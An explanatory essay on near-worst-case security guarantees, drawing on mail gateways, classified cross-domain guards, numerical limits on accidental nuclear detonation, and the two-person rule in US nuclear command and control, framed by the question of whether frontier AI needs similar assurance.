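# Near-Worst-Case Guarantees in High-Assurance Security, and Whether Frontier AI Needs Them

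## What a near-worst-case guarantee is

A near-worst-case guarantee is a claim that a stated property of a system holds for every attack or accident in a stated class, under stated assumptions, with at most a tiny chance of failure. Most security engineers don't make such claims. They expect some attacks to succeed, spend on protection until further improvement would cost more than it saves, and prepare to limit the damage. A stricter standard applies to nuclear weapons, the keys for classified communications, the links between classified and open networks, and a small number of computer systems with mathematically proved cores. Why do the people in charge of these refuse to accept breaches that other engineers tolerate? And does frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, resemble the things they protect?

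Researchers and developers disagree about how much evidence an advanced AI system needs before anyone trusts it with work that could cause great harm. Good results on typical tests are not enough if frontier AI shares the features that justify near-worst-case guarantees in other fields. But requiring these guarantees could block useful systems without making anyone safer if frontier AI lacks those features, or if nobody can meet the requirement.

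### The four parts

"The system is secure" is too vague to guarantee. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a US government guide for federal systems outside national security, defines security as freedom from conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. It leaves stakeholders to decide which assets matter and which consequences are unacceptable. A guarantee therefore starts with a property, such as "no document marked secret leaves this building's network", that is narrow enough for an observer to recognise a failure.

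The class of attacks comes from a threat model. In *Security Considerations Guidelines*, their advice to designers of internet protocols, Rescorla and Korver (2003) define a threat model as the capabilities that a designer assumes an attacker can use against a resource. In their own model, they assume that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between two computers and that the computers themselves are uncompromised, as Arkko and Farrell (2020) recount in *RFC 3552 additions*. A protocol can meet its guarantee in full under that model and still fail a user whose laptop an intruder controls. Rescorla defends this kind of exclusion in *SSL and TLS* because designers who never say which attacks they will ignore try to counter every conceivable threat and reach deadlock. Where the danger is an accident, the class consists of events such as fires, crashes and electrical faults.

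The permitted chance of failure needs a unit, such as per message or per year. If a gateway handles a million messages a day, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per message means roughly one failure a day, far more than the same chance per year would allow. US nuclear-weapon designers work to explicit numerical limits, but in other fields the limit is often stated only in words.

Assumptions are whatever must be true for the claim to follow, such as that the processor behaves as its manual describes, that the staff are honest, and that no forgotten cable runs around the checkpoint. In a computer, many of them concern the trusted computing base. CNSS (2015), the committee that sets US rules for classified and other national security systems, defines this as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. A flaw in a program can break the property only if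 the program is part of this base. Engineers who want a strong guarantee have to vouch for everything in the base, so they try to keep it small.

Put in symbols, with A for the class of attacks and ε for the permitted chance of failure, the guarantee is:

for every attack a in A: P(the property fails | a occurs and the assumptions hold) ≤ ε

The condition after the bar matters because the guarantee does not limit what happens when an assumption is false. If δ is the chance that some assumption is false, the true chance of failure under attack can be as high as ε + δ. Suppose engineers have reduced ε to one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that somebody has miswired the building. The bound on failure is then about one in a thousand, and reducing ε further barely lowers it until someone checks the wiring. Assumptions can also become false over time. NIST warns that moving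 a system into a new environment may violate the assumptions on which engineers first judged it trustworthy.

### What it is often confused with

Absolute security would hold against anything, without being limited to a class, relying on assumptions or permitting some chance of failure. NIST rules it out for every system, citing the limits of human certainty as well as cost, schedule and feasibility. In the same guide, NIST notes that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. Years without a known breach are therefore weak support for a near-worst-case claim. The evidence has to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, which usually requires an argument from the design.

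Security work ordinarily provides typical-case protection, which is measured by the average failure rate across attacks, weighted by how often each occurs. A filter that stops 97% of malicious mail may let one kind of file through every time. If that kind is rare, it barely affects the average. An attacker who discovers it will send nothing else, and the filter's failure rate against that attacker will be 100%. A near-worst-case guarantee must bound the failure rate for each attack in the class separately, so a single attack that works reliably refutes it.

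NIST asks engineers to reason in a similar way when they decide what needs protection. They should consider what can happen rather than what is likely, and judge how bad a loss would be regardless of its cause or probability. In the guide's example, a driver with a flat tyre loses control of a moving car whether a pothole or a knife caused the flat. A near-worst-case guarantee does use probability, through ε, but only after the class has fixed which events the defender must handle.

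A strict rule with weak evidence behind it is harder to spot, because it can look like a guarantee on paper. For example, an organisation may forbid secret documents ever to leave its network but rely on a form that each employee signs once a year. The rule lacks assurance, which CNSS defines as the grounds for confidence that security controls are effective. An assurance case sets out those grounds as a structured argument with its evidence, and a safety case does the same for a claim of safety. NIST similarly distinguishes trust, which people can place in a system for no good reason, from trustworthiness, which requires evidence. NIST adds that the evidence should grow with the consequences of loss, and that compliance with a checklist does not by itself support a claim of adequate security.

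Two products can come with the same promise but very different evidence for it. The seL4 project maintains an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart, and publishes machine-checked proofs about it. The project compares those proofs with the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying computer security. At the standard's highest level, evaluators require a formal chain from the security policy to the design specification, but accept an informal mapping from the design to the program code. The seL4 proofs continue through the code to the binary, the instructions that the processor runs. The informal mapping could miss a mistake made in turning a correct design into code, a kind of mistake the longer proof is meant to rule out. However, the project cautions that using seL4 does not automatically satisfy every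 objective in a security evaluation.

### Floors and residual risk

No protection is complete, and CNSS calls the risk that remains after security measures "residual risk". Before a US government system goes into use, a named official authorises its operation and explicitly accepts the residual risk to the agency's work, its assets and individuals. How much the official should accept depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk it will take on to get a result it wants.

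A floor limits that discretion, and NIST includes one in its definition of an adequately secure system. A system below the minimum tolerable levels of security counts as insecure, whatever its other strengths and however much it would cost to fix. Above those levels, it must be as secure as reasonably practicable, so engineers keep improving it until the next improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice in cost, schedule or performance, or an unacceptable change in how people work. NIST allows that experience in use may raise the minimum over time.

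NIST wrote this for ordinary federal systems, so ordinary and strict settings both have a minimum. They differ in what that minimum contains. For an office network, it might be current patches and a second login factor, which lower the rate of breaches but don't bound what a determined attacker can do. In a near-worst-case setting, the minimum is itself a claim about every attack in the class, which is far more expensive to make non-negotiable and far harder to demonstrate.

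### Two gateways for mail

Gateways inspect mail entering companies and mail crossing the boundaries of classified networks. *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a financial firm of about 4,000 staff that received 1,800 malicious emails in a single campaign, each posing as an urgent invoice. The filtering service stopped 1,750. Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that reached inboxes. Thirteen of those clicks did no harm because nearly all the firm's devices had current patches, but one installed the malware. The firm detected and blocked the malware's attempt to contact its operator, then cleaned the device within a few hours.

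By the usual standard this was a success. The filter missed 2.8% of the messages, staff clicked on 28% of those, and 7% of the clicks led to an infection, so there was one infection per 1,800 messages. No layer came close to that rate alone. NCSC's *Phishing attacks*, the guidance that accompanies the case, tells organisations to expect that some attacks will always get through. It also explains why a firm should not simply tighten the filter. Blocking everything suspicious would lose genuine mail, while sending it all to a junk folder would leave staff to sort through it, and they may click on a bad link there. The guidance recommends adjusting the rules towards the "best compromise" for the business.

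The same rate offers little protection against a patient attacker. If each message had an independent one-in-1,800 chance of causing an infection, a campaign of 10,000 messages would cause at least one with a probability above 99%. Even that calculation understates the risk, because the original campaign was not tailored to individual recipients, and an attacker who learned which 50 messages had got past the filter would send more like those.

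On the classified side, CNSS's *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2006) defines a "high assurance guard" as a hardware and software device that enforces security rules on messages and directory traffic between enclaves of different classification, such as unclassified and secret. The definition includes no failure rate or list of attackers, so those in the right-hand column below are inferred from the device's purpose.

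| Part of the guarantee | Company mail gateway | Gateway to a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Malicious mail does no serious or lasting damage to the business | No secret information reaches the open network unless the release rules allow it |
| Class of attacks | The campaigns that firms of this kind usually meet | Any message that a well-funded and patient adversary can get to the guard, including from malicious software already on the secret side |
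| Permitted chance of failure | Occasional infections, if staff contain them quickly | Close to zero over the guard's whole service life |
| Assumptions | Staff report odd mail, devices have current patches, someone is on call | The guard's own hardware and software work, documents carry the right labels, no other route joins the networks |

The standards differ first in whether the defender can recover from a failure. The firm could seize and clean an infected machine, so its later layers made up for the filter's misses. Nobody can take back a secret that a foreign intelligence service has copied, and detecting the leak afterward does much less good. Protection therefore depends almost entirely on the guard itself.

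They also differ in which mistakes are more acceptable. NIST describes a restrictive default in which a mechanism allows only what the policy explicitly allows. A firm that ran its mail this way would lose orders and invoices, but a guard's operators can accept delayed or missing messages in exchange for the property. A near-worst-case guarantee is usually strong because it covers very little. The table includes no guarantee that mail will arrive or that the information crossing the boundary is true.

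The last difference is that the firm can judge its defences by counting emails, clicks and infections, while confidence in a guard has to come from its design and from what evaluators can establish about it before anyone connects it. An adversary who gets secrets through a guard has strong reason to leave no sign of it, so nobody can tell from a clean log whether the guard is sound or has been quietly defeated.

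### The four settings

People responsible for US nuclear weapons must keep them safe, secure and under authorised control, despite accidents, theft attempts and disloyal insiders. This combination is called surety. Custodians of the keys to classified communications must account for each key throughout its life, because an adversary with a copy can read the traffic it protects without anyone noticing. Operators of cross-domain guards, such as the classified gateway, must let some data pass between networks of different classification while blocking the rest. People who build systems on verified kernels such as seL4 rely on a mathematical proof that the kernel meets its specification, and must secure everything the proof doesn't cover.

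Official definitions of security in these settings take account of cost and acceptable risk. The 2006 CNSS glossary defined adequate security as security commensurate with the risk and the magnitude of harm, achieved in part through "cost-effective" controls. It also defined accreditation, the decision that let a system go into service, as a formal declaration that the system could operate at an acceptable level of risk. These definitions are evidence against the simplest form of the common claim that security comes first in these settings and cost does not matter, but the claim still needs testing.

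## Numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation

US policy requires a nuclear weapon always to detonate on its target when the President orders it, and never to detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, separates the two demands. It treats "always" as a matter of reliability, the chance that the weapon performs as designed, and "never" as a matter of how the weapon's parts fail. A bomb destroyed by a fuel fire fails the first demand but meets the second, provided it does not produce a nuclear explosion.

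For the "never" half, officials have set numerical values for ε, the permitted chance of failure. These values cover accidents and malfunctions, while coded locks and the two-person rule guard against deliberate misuse.

### The three limits

Engineers distinguish between normal and abnormal environments for a nuclear weapon. The weapon should still work after exposure to normal environments, such as extreme cold, the jolt of a missile launch or a two-inch drop in its container. In abnormal environments, which include aircraft crashes, lightning strikes, fires and bullets, it may stop working but must not detonate. A release of nuclear energy counts as a detonation if it exceeds the energy of four pounds of TNT.

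| Condition | Highest permitted chance of nuclear detonation | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals | One in a billion | Weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before the enabling signals | One in a million | Accident or exposure |
| High explosive set off at a single point | One in a million | One-point initiation |

The last row concerns the high explosive inside every weapon, which a crash or fire is likely to set off at a single point. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires the nuclear design itself to meet this limit, without help from a separate safing device such as a switch.

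The limits are strictest during the years when nobody intends to use the weapon, and they loosen once a crew begins to use it. The manual permits a one-in-10,000 chance that a malfunction detonates a missile's warhead between launch and the final arming signal. After a bomb receives its pre-arm signal, the limit for a detonation that would endanger the aircraft is one in 1,000.

### What earlier designs risked

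Until the late 1950s, crews inserted a weapon's nuclear material only shortly before use. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history and defence of current methods, Sandia National Laboratories engineer Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 further accidents and incidents over the next decade. None could have caused a nuclear detonation, because the material was not in place.

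Designers then moved to sealed weapons, with the nuclear material built in at the factory. These could be used at shorter notice, but their safety depended on switches and sensors. Many of the switches had a small motor that turned them on when it received a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, and a loose wire could supply the same voltage. The sensors responded to acceleration or air pressure, which change in much the same way whether a crew drops a bomb on purpose or by accident.

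On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two four-megaton hydrogen bombs (National Security Archive, 2022). As the aircraft came apart, it pulled out the first bomb's safing pins. The bomb's parachute opened, its battery started, and it went through the normal steps of an attack until it reached a switch still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb" (Los Angeles Times, 2013). Jones found that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed or operated during the breakup, as Weaver recounts. He also knew of other flights on which a short circuit or human error had turned on the same kind of switch.

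The second bomb's parachute did not open, so it completed less of the sequence. But its switch ended up in the "armed" setting, which the History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* attributes to the force of the crash. The same accident therefore defeated every safeguard except the switch on one bomb and moved the switch on the other. A designer who assumed that the switch would hold in any crash would have been wrong about the second bomb.

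The high explosive was the main danger in the two later crashes. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near the village of Palomares, Spain, and the explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. Workers shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. In January 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, destroying all four of its bombs and spreading plutonium across the ice. Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, but both caused serious contamination, which none of the three limits covers.

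### How officials chose the numbers

Early attempts to set a limit were based on what the public might tolerate. According to Weaver, one Defense Department study assumed that people would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. For weapons loaded on aircraft, a second study gave figures of one in five per decade for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb.

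By the late 1960s, agencies could not agree on what such figures counted. A typical requirement put the chance of premature detonation at one in a million without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, worried about how people might read it. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history by a former Sandia safety manager, reconstructs Walske's reasoning. If the figure meant per weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be:

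10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

No official could have defended that. Sandia's engineers had actually meant one in a million per accident, for one weapon involved in it. Walske kept their figure for accidents and looked for a lower one for everyday storage and handling. One in a billion per weapon lifetime gave:

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

Stevens calls this "probably an acceptable level of risk". Walske issued the standards on 14 March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash, but the crash did not prompt them, because discussions had begun in 1967.

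The one-in-a-billion limit therefore came from dividing a politically tolerable risk by the size of the stockpile. No measurement had shown that a weapon could meet it. The one-in-a-million limit applies only once an accident has happened, so it does not restrict the number of accidents. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 US accidents in which a weapon's explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. If each had involved one weapon that exactly met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about one in 31,000. Twice as many accidents would have doubled that chance, however well the weapons performed. Weapon designers could not control the number of accidents, but the Air Force could, and it reduced the number by ending its airborne alert flights after the Thule accident.

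### Making a weapon fail safely

Walske told the laboratories' parent agency that he did not expect the standards to add to development time or cost. Sandia's new safety department soon found that existing weapons couldn't be shown to meet them. Earlier designers had assumed, without testing, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. When Sandia engineers exposed components to fire and crushing, circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers displayed the wreckage in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting officials.

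Their answer, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, rests on four principles. The first is isolation. Designers enclose the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. The space inside is called the exclusion region.

Authorised signals pass through the barrier by way of the stronglink, a switch built to withstand severe heat, shock and voltage. It opens only for a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and it locks in the safe position if it receives any other pattern. Designers choose a pattern that neither lightning nor a damaged circuit is likely to reproduce, a principle called incompatibility. A modern weapon has two stronglinks. A person must enter the pattern for the first, because the weapon does not store it. The second responds when the weapon senses the trajectory of a real attack. A bomb that falls out of a broken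 aircraft may follow a similar trajectory, as happened at Goldsboro, but the first stronglink will not open unless someone has entered its pattern.

No barrier survives every fire, so designers add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a much lower level of heat or force than the stronglink. Once the weaklink has failed, the weapon cannot detonate even if the barrier later fails. Under this principle, called inoperability, designers need to show that the weaklink always fails before the barrier, rather than analyze every possible fire. They can base this on a measurable property, such as a melting point, that does not depend on how the fire began.

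The order of failure matters because nobody can list every accident. In 2008, a maintenance crew at a Wyoming missile base discovered that a fire had burned in a silo five days earlier. Weaver traces the fire to a power interruption, a battery charger that leaked hydrogen, poor ventilation, a flammable shotgun case and a large amount of duct tape. No planner would have listed this combination as a test condition. Donnell defines assured safety as safety that holds whether or not the designer foresaw the accident, and the order of failure makes such a claim plausible.

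The claim holds only if heat reaches the weaklink in time, so the handbook advises placing the weaklink beside the stronglink where possible. Otherwise, a fire that heated only one end of a weapon could destroy the gateway while the weaklink was still cool.

The fourth principle is independence. The two stronglinks use different patterns so that if a hidden flaw disables one, the other should still hold. Donnell reports that designs need at least three safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. Several are needed because designers can rarely show that any single device is reliable to one in a million.

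### What tests can establish

Suppose that each test of a device has the same independent chance p of failure. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred tests without a nuclear detonation would support a claim that the probability of one is at most one in 100. Supporting a limit of one in a million per accident would take about three million tests, each subjecting a new weapon to a realistic accident, because a useful test destroys the hardware. To support a limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime, engineers would have to observe about three billion weapons from assembly to retirement without a detonation.

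The accident record is far too small to show that US weapons meet the limit. Physicist Ray Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* reports that he told Congress in 1990 that the weapons' nuclear safety record was perfect. He was right that no accident had produced a nuclear detonation. But if Donnell's 32 accidents are treated as 32 equal trials, the rule gives an upper bound of about 9% per accident, roughly 90,000 times the permitted limit. Excluding the early accidents in which the weapon had no nuclear material installed, and so could not have produced a nuclear detonation, would raise the bound further.

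More money for testing would not solve the problem. Donnell points out that laboratories lack the facilities to reproduce some of the specified environments, and argues that no number of destructive tests could cover uncertainty about what accidents will be like. The 3/n rule holds only if tests resemble real events, so testing weapons in three million identical fuel fires would show very little about how they would behave in a crash that combines fire with crushing and a live electrical cable.

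Two papers from 1993 examined the same limit for software that controls aircraft and other safety-critical machines. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing could not confirm the failure rates such systems require. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates, because confirming that the versions fail independently would require tests just as long.

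Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if an engineer knows almost nothing about a system beforehand and then watches it run without failure for some period, the engineer should give it roughly an even chance of running that long again without failure. A thousand hours without failure justify even odds on another thousand, but no confidence about the next billion. To justify a stronger claim, the engineer must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

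Such grounds are easier to find for a weaklink than for a complex program. The weaklink is a simple part that fails because of known physics, and engineers can test the melting point of its material many times at little cost. A program has no equivalent property that determines how it will behave on untested inputs. The 1993 arguments therefore rule out proving the nuclear limits by testing whole weapons, but not by reasoning from well-understood parts.

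### When safeguards fail together

That argument has to combine the failure rates of separate subsystems, and Weaver describes how designers do this. Two subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents give a combined failure rate of one in a million, and three give one in a billion. Supporting the one-in-1,000 rate for each subsystem takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure, such as a bad batch of material used in both subsystems, defeats them together. Let p be the failure rate of each safeguard and β the share of its failures that also disable the other. The chance that both fail is approximately:

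βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two safeguards each fail with a probability of one in 1,000 and share no failures, the probability that both fail is one in a million. If a tenth of failures are shared, the shared failures alone raise that probability to one in 10,000, and independent failures add less than 1% to it. Both safeguards are then about 100 times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. A third safeguard vulnerable to the same shared causes would barely help, because the probability that all three fail would stay near one in 10,000.

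Even if only one failure in 1,000 is shared, the combined rate doubles to about two in a million. To detect an overlap that small by testing, engineers would need to observe thousands of failures of a device that fails only once in 1,000 trials. That would require millions of tests, which multiplying the failure rates was meant to avoid.

Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. Designers can remove known shared causes of failure by using different patterns, materials and mechanisms. A severe fire can still threaten both stronglinks at once, whatever their patterns, so protection against it depends on the weaklink failing before they do. An error in that part of the argument would affect the whole weapon. The chance of such an error is part of δ, the chance that an assumption is false, which the one-in-a-million figure leaves out.

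### The older weapons

Walske's standards applied to future designs, and thousands of older weapons stayed in service. In 1974, Sandia vice-president Glenn Fowler warned in a letter that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems serious enough to require retirement or modification. According to the National Security Archive, drawing on Stevens, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Some senior officials reacted angrily to the burned circuit boards, which they took as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

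The dispute became public in May 1990. Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all US weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories gave testimony that undercut this claim (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*, 1990). The laboratory scientists unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A short-range missile off bombers on alert (Roanoke Times, 1990).

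The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists to review the stockpile. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from their report, described concerns about several weapons systems and the risk that an accident could disperse plutonium or "even generate a nuclear yield". Only half the weapons in the stockpile had the modern safety architecture, 22 years after Walske's letter. The full report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), also called for better data and credible safety analyses.

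The government had already taken the SRAM-A off alert bombers temporarily. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently banned crews from loading it on alert B-52s in peacetime. A few years later the Los Alamos Study Group, which favours a smaller arsenal, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that weapon retirements had helped to resolve most of the panel's concerns.

For two decades, then, the limits were a minimum standard for new weapons only. Current rules for the aircraft, missiles and equipment that carry weapons still take the same approach. The Department of the Air Force (2023) does not require changes to an operational system solely because safety criteria have become stricter since it entered service.

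### Targets and evidence

The Defense Department's manual accurately calls the limits "design criteria". They define what the argument for a weapon's safety has to support, and they rule out designs for which nobody could construct such an argument. For example, nobody could show that a weapon with a motor-driven switch that any 28-volt wire can turn on meets a one-in-a-million limit. The numbers were useful as targets even before anyone knew how to meet them, because they forced agencies to agree on units and gave Sandia's engineers a standard by which to condemn existing hardware.

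These limits are much weaker as evidence. The handbook says that all current US warheads meet the criteria, but that conclusion depends on analysis, computer models and tests of parts. The Air Force asks designers to show a "calculated probability" for some of its own limits, including one in a trillion per missile lifetime for an accidental programmed launch from the ground. Such a figure can only come from calculation. If a calculation omits a shared cause of failure, its result can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more without the error showing up in the accident record.

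Some parts of the case have much stronger evidence than others. Engineers have good evidence that a weaklink will fail before a stronglink in the same heat, because they can test the materials directly. They have weaker evidence that the two stronglinks share no flaw and that every weapon leaves the factory as designed. Independent reviewers challenge the designers on these points, and laboratories take apart sample weapons throughout their service life to look for defects. These checks can find mistakes, but they can't show that the probability is one in a million rather than one in 100,000. Stevens, who spent three decades on the problem, wrote that the public should understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

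## The two-person rule in nuclear command and control

The limits on accidental detonation do not cover someone who tries to arm, launch or steal a nuclear weapon. Unlike the temperature at which a weaklink fails, the chance that a trusted officer will turn disloyal next year cannot be measured. The US armed forces therefore organise nuclear work so that one disloyal, unstable or careless person should not be able to do serious harm. Their best-known method is the two-person rule, which the Air Force calls the two-person concept. Custodians of cryptographic keys follow a version of it.

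### What the second person is for

The rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each of them to be certified under the personnel reliability programme, to have completed surety training, to be assigned to the task and to know its surety requirements. Each must also be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act promptly, and anyone who detects one must step in at once to stop it.

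The other conditions would achieve little if the partner could not detect a wrong act. If a technician swaps two cables to bypass a safety device, a partner who does not know the wiring cannot tell this from routine work. If d is the chance that the partner recognises the act and stops it in time, a lone wrongdoer succeeds with probability 1 − d. When the partner does not understand the task, d is close to zero, so the second person adds almost no protection.

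The Air Force restricts who may work together for similar reasons. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. A guard who controls entry to an area cannot count as the partner of someone inside. People with "Sigma 14" access, who have seen Energy Department information about ways to bypass a weapon's protections, cannot join any team that may have access to a weapon. Such a person could presumably do something an ordinary partner would not recognise as wrong.

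An area that contains a weapon is a no-lone zone. A person alone in the zone violates the rule if they had a chance to tamper with the weapon, even if they touched nothing. If three people are working there, one may use a lavatory out of sight of the others, provided the lavatory gives no access to the weapon. Investigators therefore judge what a person could have done rather than what such people usually do, as a near-worst-case guarantee requires.

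The U.S. Air Force now describes the rule more modestly. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave the rule's purpose as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act". The current purpose is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more accurate, because partners can be distracted and the rule has exceptions. Staff may depart from it in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. Some fighters that carry nuclear bombs have a single seat, so nobody can watch the pilot in flight.

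### From the President to the missile crew

If warning systems detect an attack, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). To order a nuclear strike, the President proves their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and communicates the order through the "football", a case that an aide carries (International Business Times, *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*). The armed forces then send a coded message to the crews. The crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons, according to the Department of Defense handbook.

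The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires two certified officers to be on duty in each underground launch control centre for the Minuteman III, the US land-based missile. Both must authenticate an order before starting a command to enable or launch a missile. They then operate separate switches at the same time, and the switches are placed so that one person cannot work them all.

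One officer may sleep during a shift, but numbered seals on the launch panels show whether anyone has opened them, and a two-person team checks the seals at every crew change. Both officers must be awake when the container of authenticators is unlocked, when someone has opened or entered codes, when the blast door is not secured, or when there is a visitor. The visitor rule has an exception for a few senior commanders who meet strict conditions.

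Because the two officers might also conspire, at least two control centres in each squadron must monitor every missile and be able to block its launch. A launch command from one centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other crews time to notice and cancel the command. Commands from two centres remove the delay, so a genuine order need not wait. If only one centre can monitor a missile and block its launch, staff must make the missile safe or work under special rules that keep both officers awake.

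The Air Force divides the codes in the same way. No individual, courier team or installation team may have access to a combination of codes and devices that reveals everything needed to enable or launch a weapon.

### Coded locks and screened people

Thieves might overpower a two-person team, or the team might help them. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for US weapons in Europe in 1962, when allied forces had close access to many of them. Some weapons also contain a device that destroys critical parts when it detects tampering.

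The Department of Defense describes such controls as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A lock that only delays thieves is still valuable, because security forces have orders to recover a lost weapon immediately. But a lock protects a weapon only if its owners keep the code secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years kept the missiles' unlock codes set to all zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

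The personnel reliability programme is meant to reduce the chance that anyone on a team would misuse a weapon. Before certifying someone, officials investigate the person's background, arrange a medical evaluation, check personnel records and qualifications, and hold an interview. Supervisors keep evaluating people after certification. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (1997), an older version of the current instruction, directed staff to report unreliable colleagues and any problems of their own. Its threat model included skilled insiders, since it defined a "cognizant agent" to include anyone whose normal duties provide the knowledge and opportunity to tamper with critical parts or codes.

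Officials cannot multiply the odds that each of two screened people is disloyal to get the odds that both are, because the risks are not independent. The same is true of mechanical safeguards that share a cause of failure. Conspirators choose their partners, and colleagues share commanders, living quarters and grievances.

### The four surety standards

The two-person rule is one of many measures that support four official standards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that took effect that December, requires measures to prevent:

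- a nuclear yield from a weapon that has been in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned
- deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon, except under war orders or at the direction of competent authority
- inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing in all normal and credible abnormal environments
- unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised arming, launch or release

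The fourth standard used to require only "adequate security", as quoted in 2020 in Department of Defense doctrine for the Air Force. Digital means now include access through hardware, software and any other mechanism that stores or communicates data. The two-person rule gives little protection against this kind of access because it controls who can be near a weapon, and an intruder on a network may be in another country. The network that supports the President's control of nuclear forces consists of about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The instruction makes the National Security Agency responsible for finding vulnerabilities in the software and hardware of weapon systems.

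The new wording did not take effect everywhere at once, because changes to the standards apply only after the department and the armed services publish their own revised rules. Until then, the older rules remain in force.

"Prevent" is also a weaker word here than in ordinary speech. The department defines it as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that it "does not imply absolute assurance". The four standards set no numerical limit on deliberate misuse, so the permitted chance of failure is a matter of judgement. For nuclear risks that it can estimate, the Air Force has added three categories above the usual "high": "very high", "extreme" and "existential". Its major commands can accept risks up to "high", but accepting a higher risk requires the agreement of a more senior authority, whom the Office of the Secretary of Defense helps to identify.

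### The exception at the top

These safeguards protect the President's decision from interference by others, but not against a bad decision by the President. The 2024 instruction makes the President the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons and treats a detonation as unauthorised if the President has not approved it. A reckless presidential order is therefore outside the class of attacks that a near-worst-case guarantee would cover here.

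According to a congressional briefing quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the President "does not need the concurrence" of military advisers or Congress to order a nuclear launch. The advisers may offer counsel but must then pass on and carry out the order. The two missile officers who authenticate it confirm that it is genuine but do not assess whether it is wise. Officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but a crew underground would have only minutes to decide and very little information. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) expresses doubt that refusal would stop a president willing to dismiss anyone who objected.

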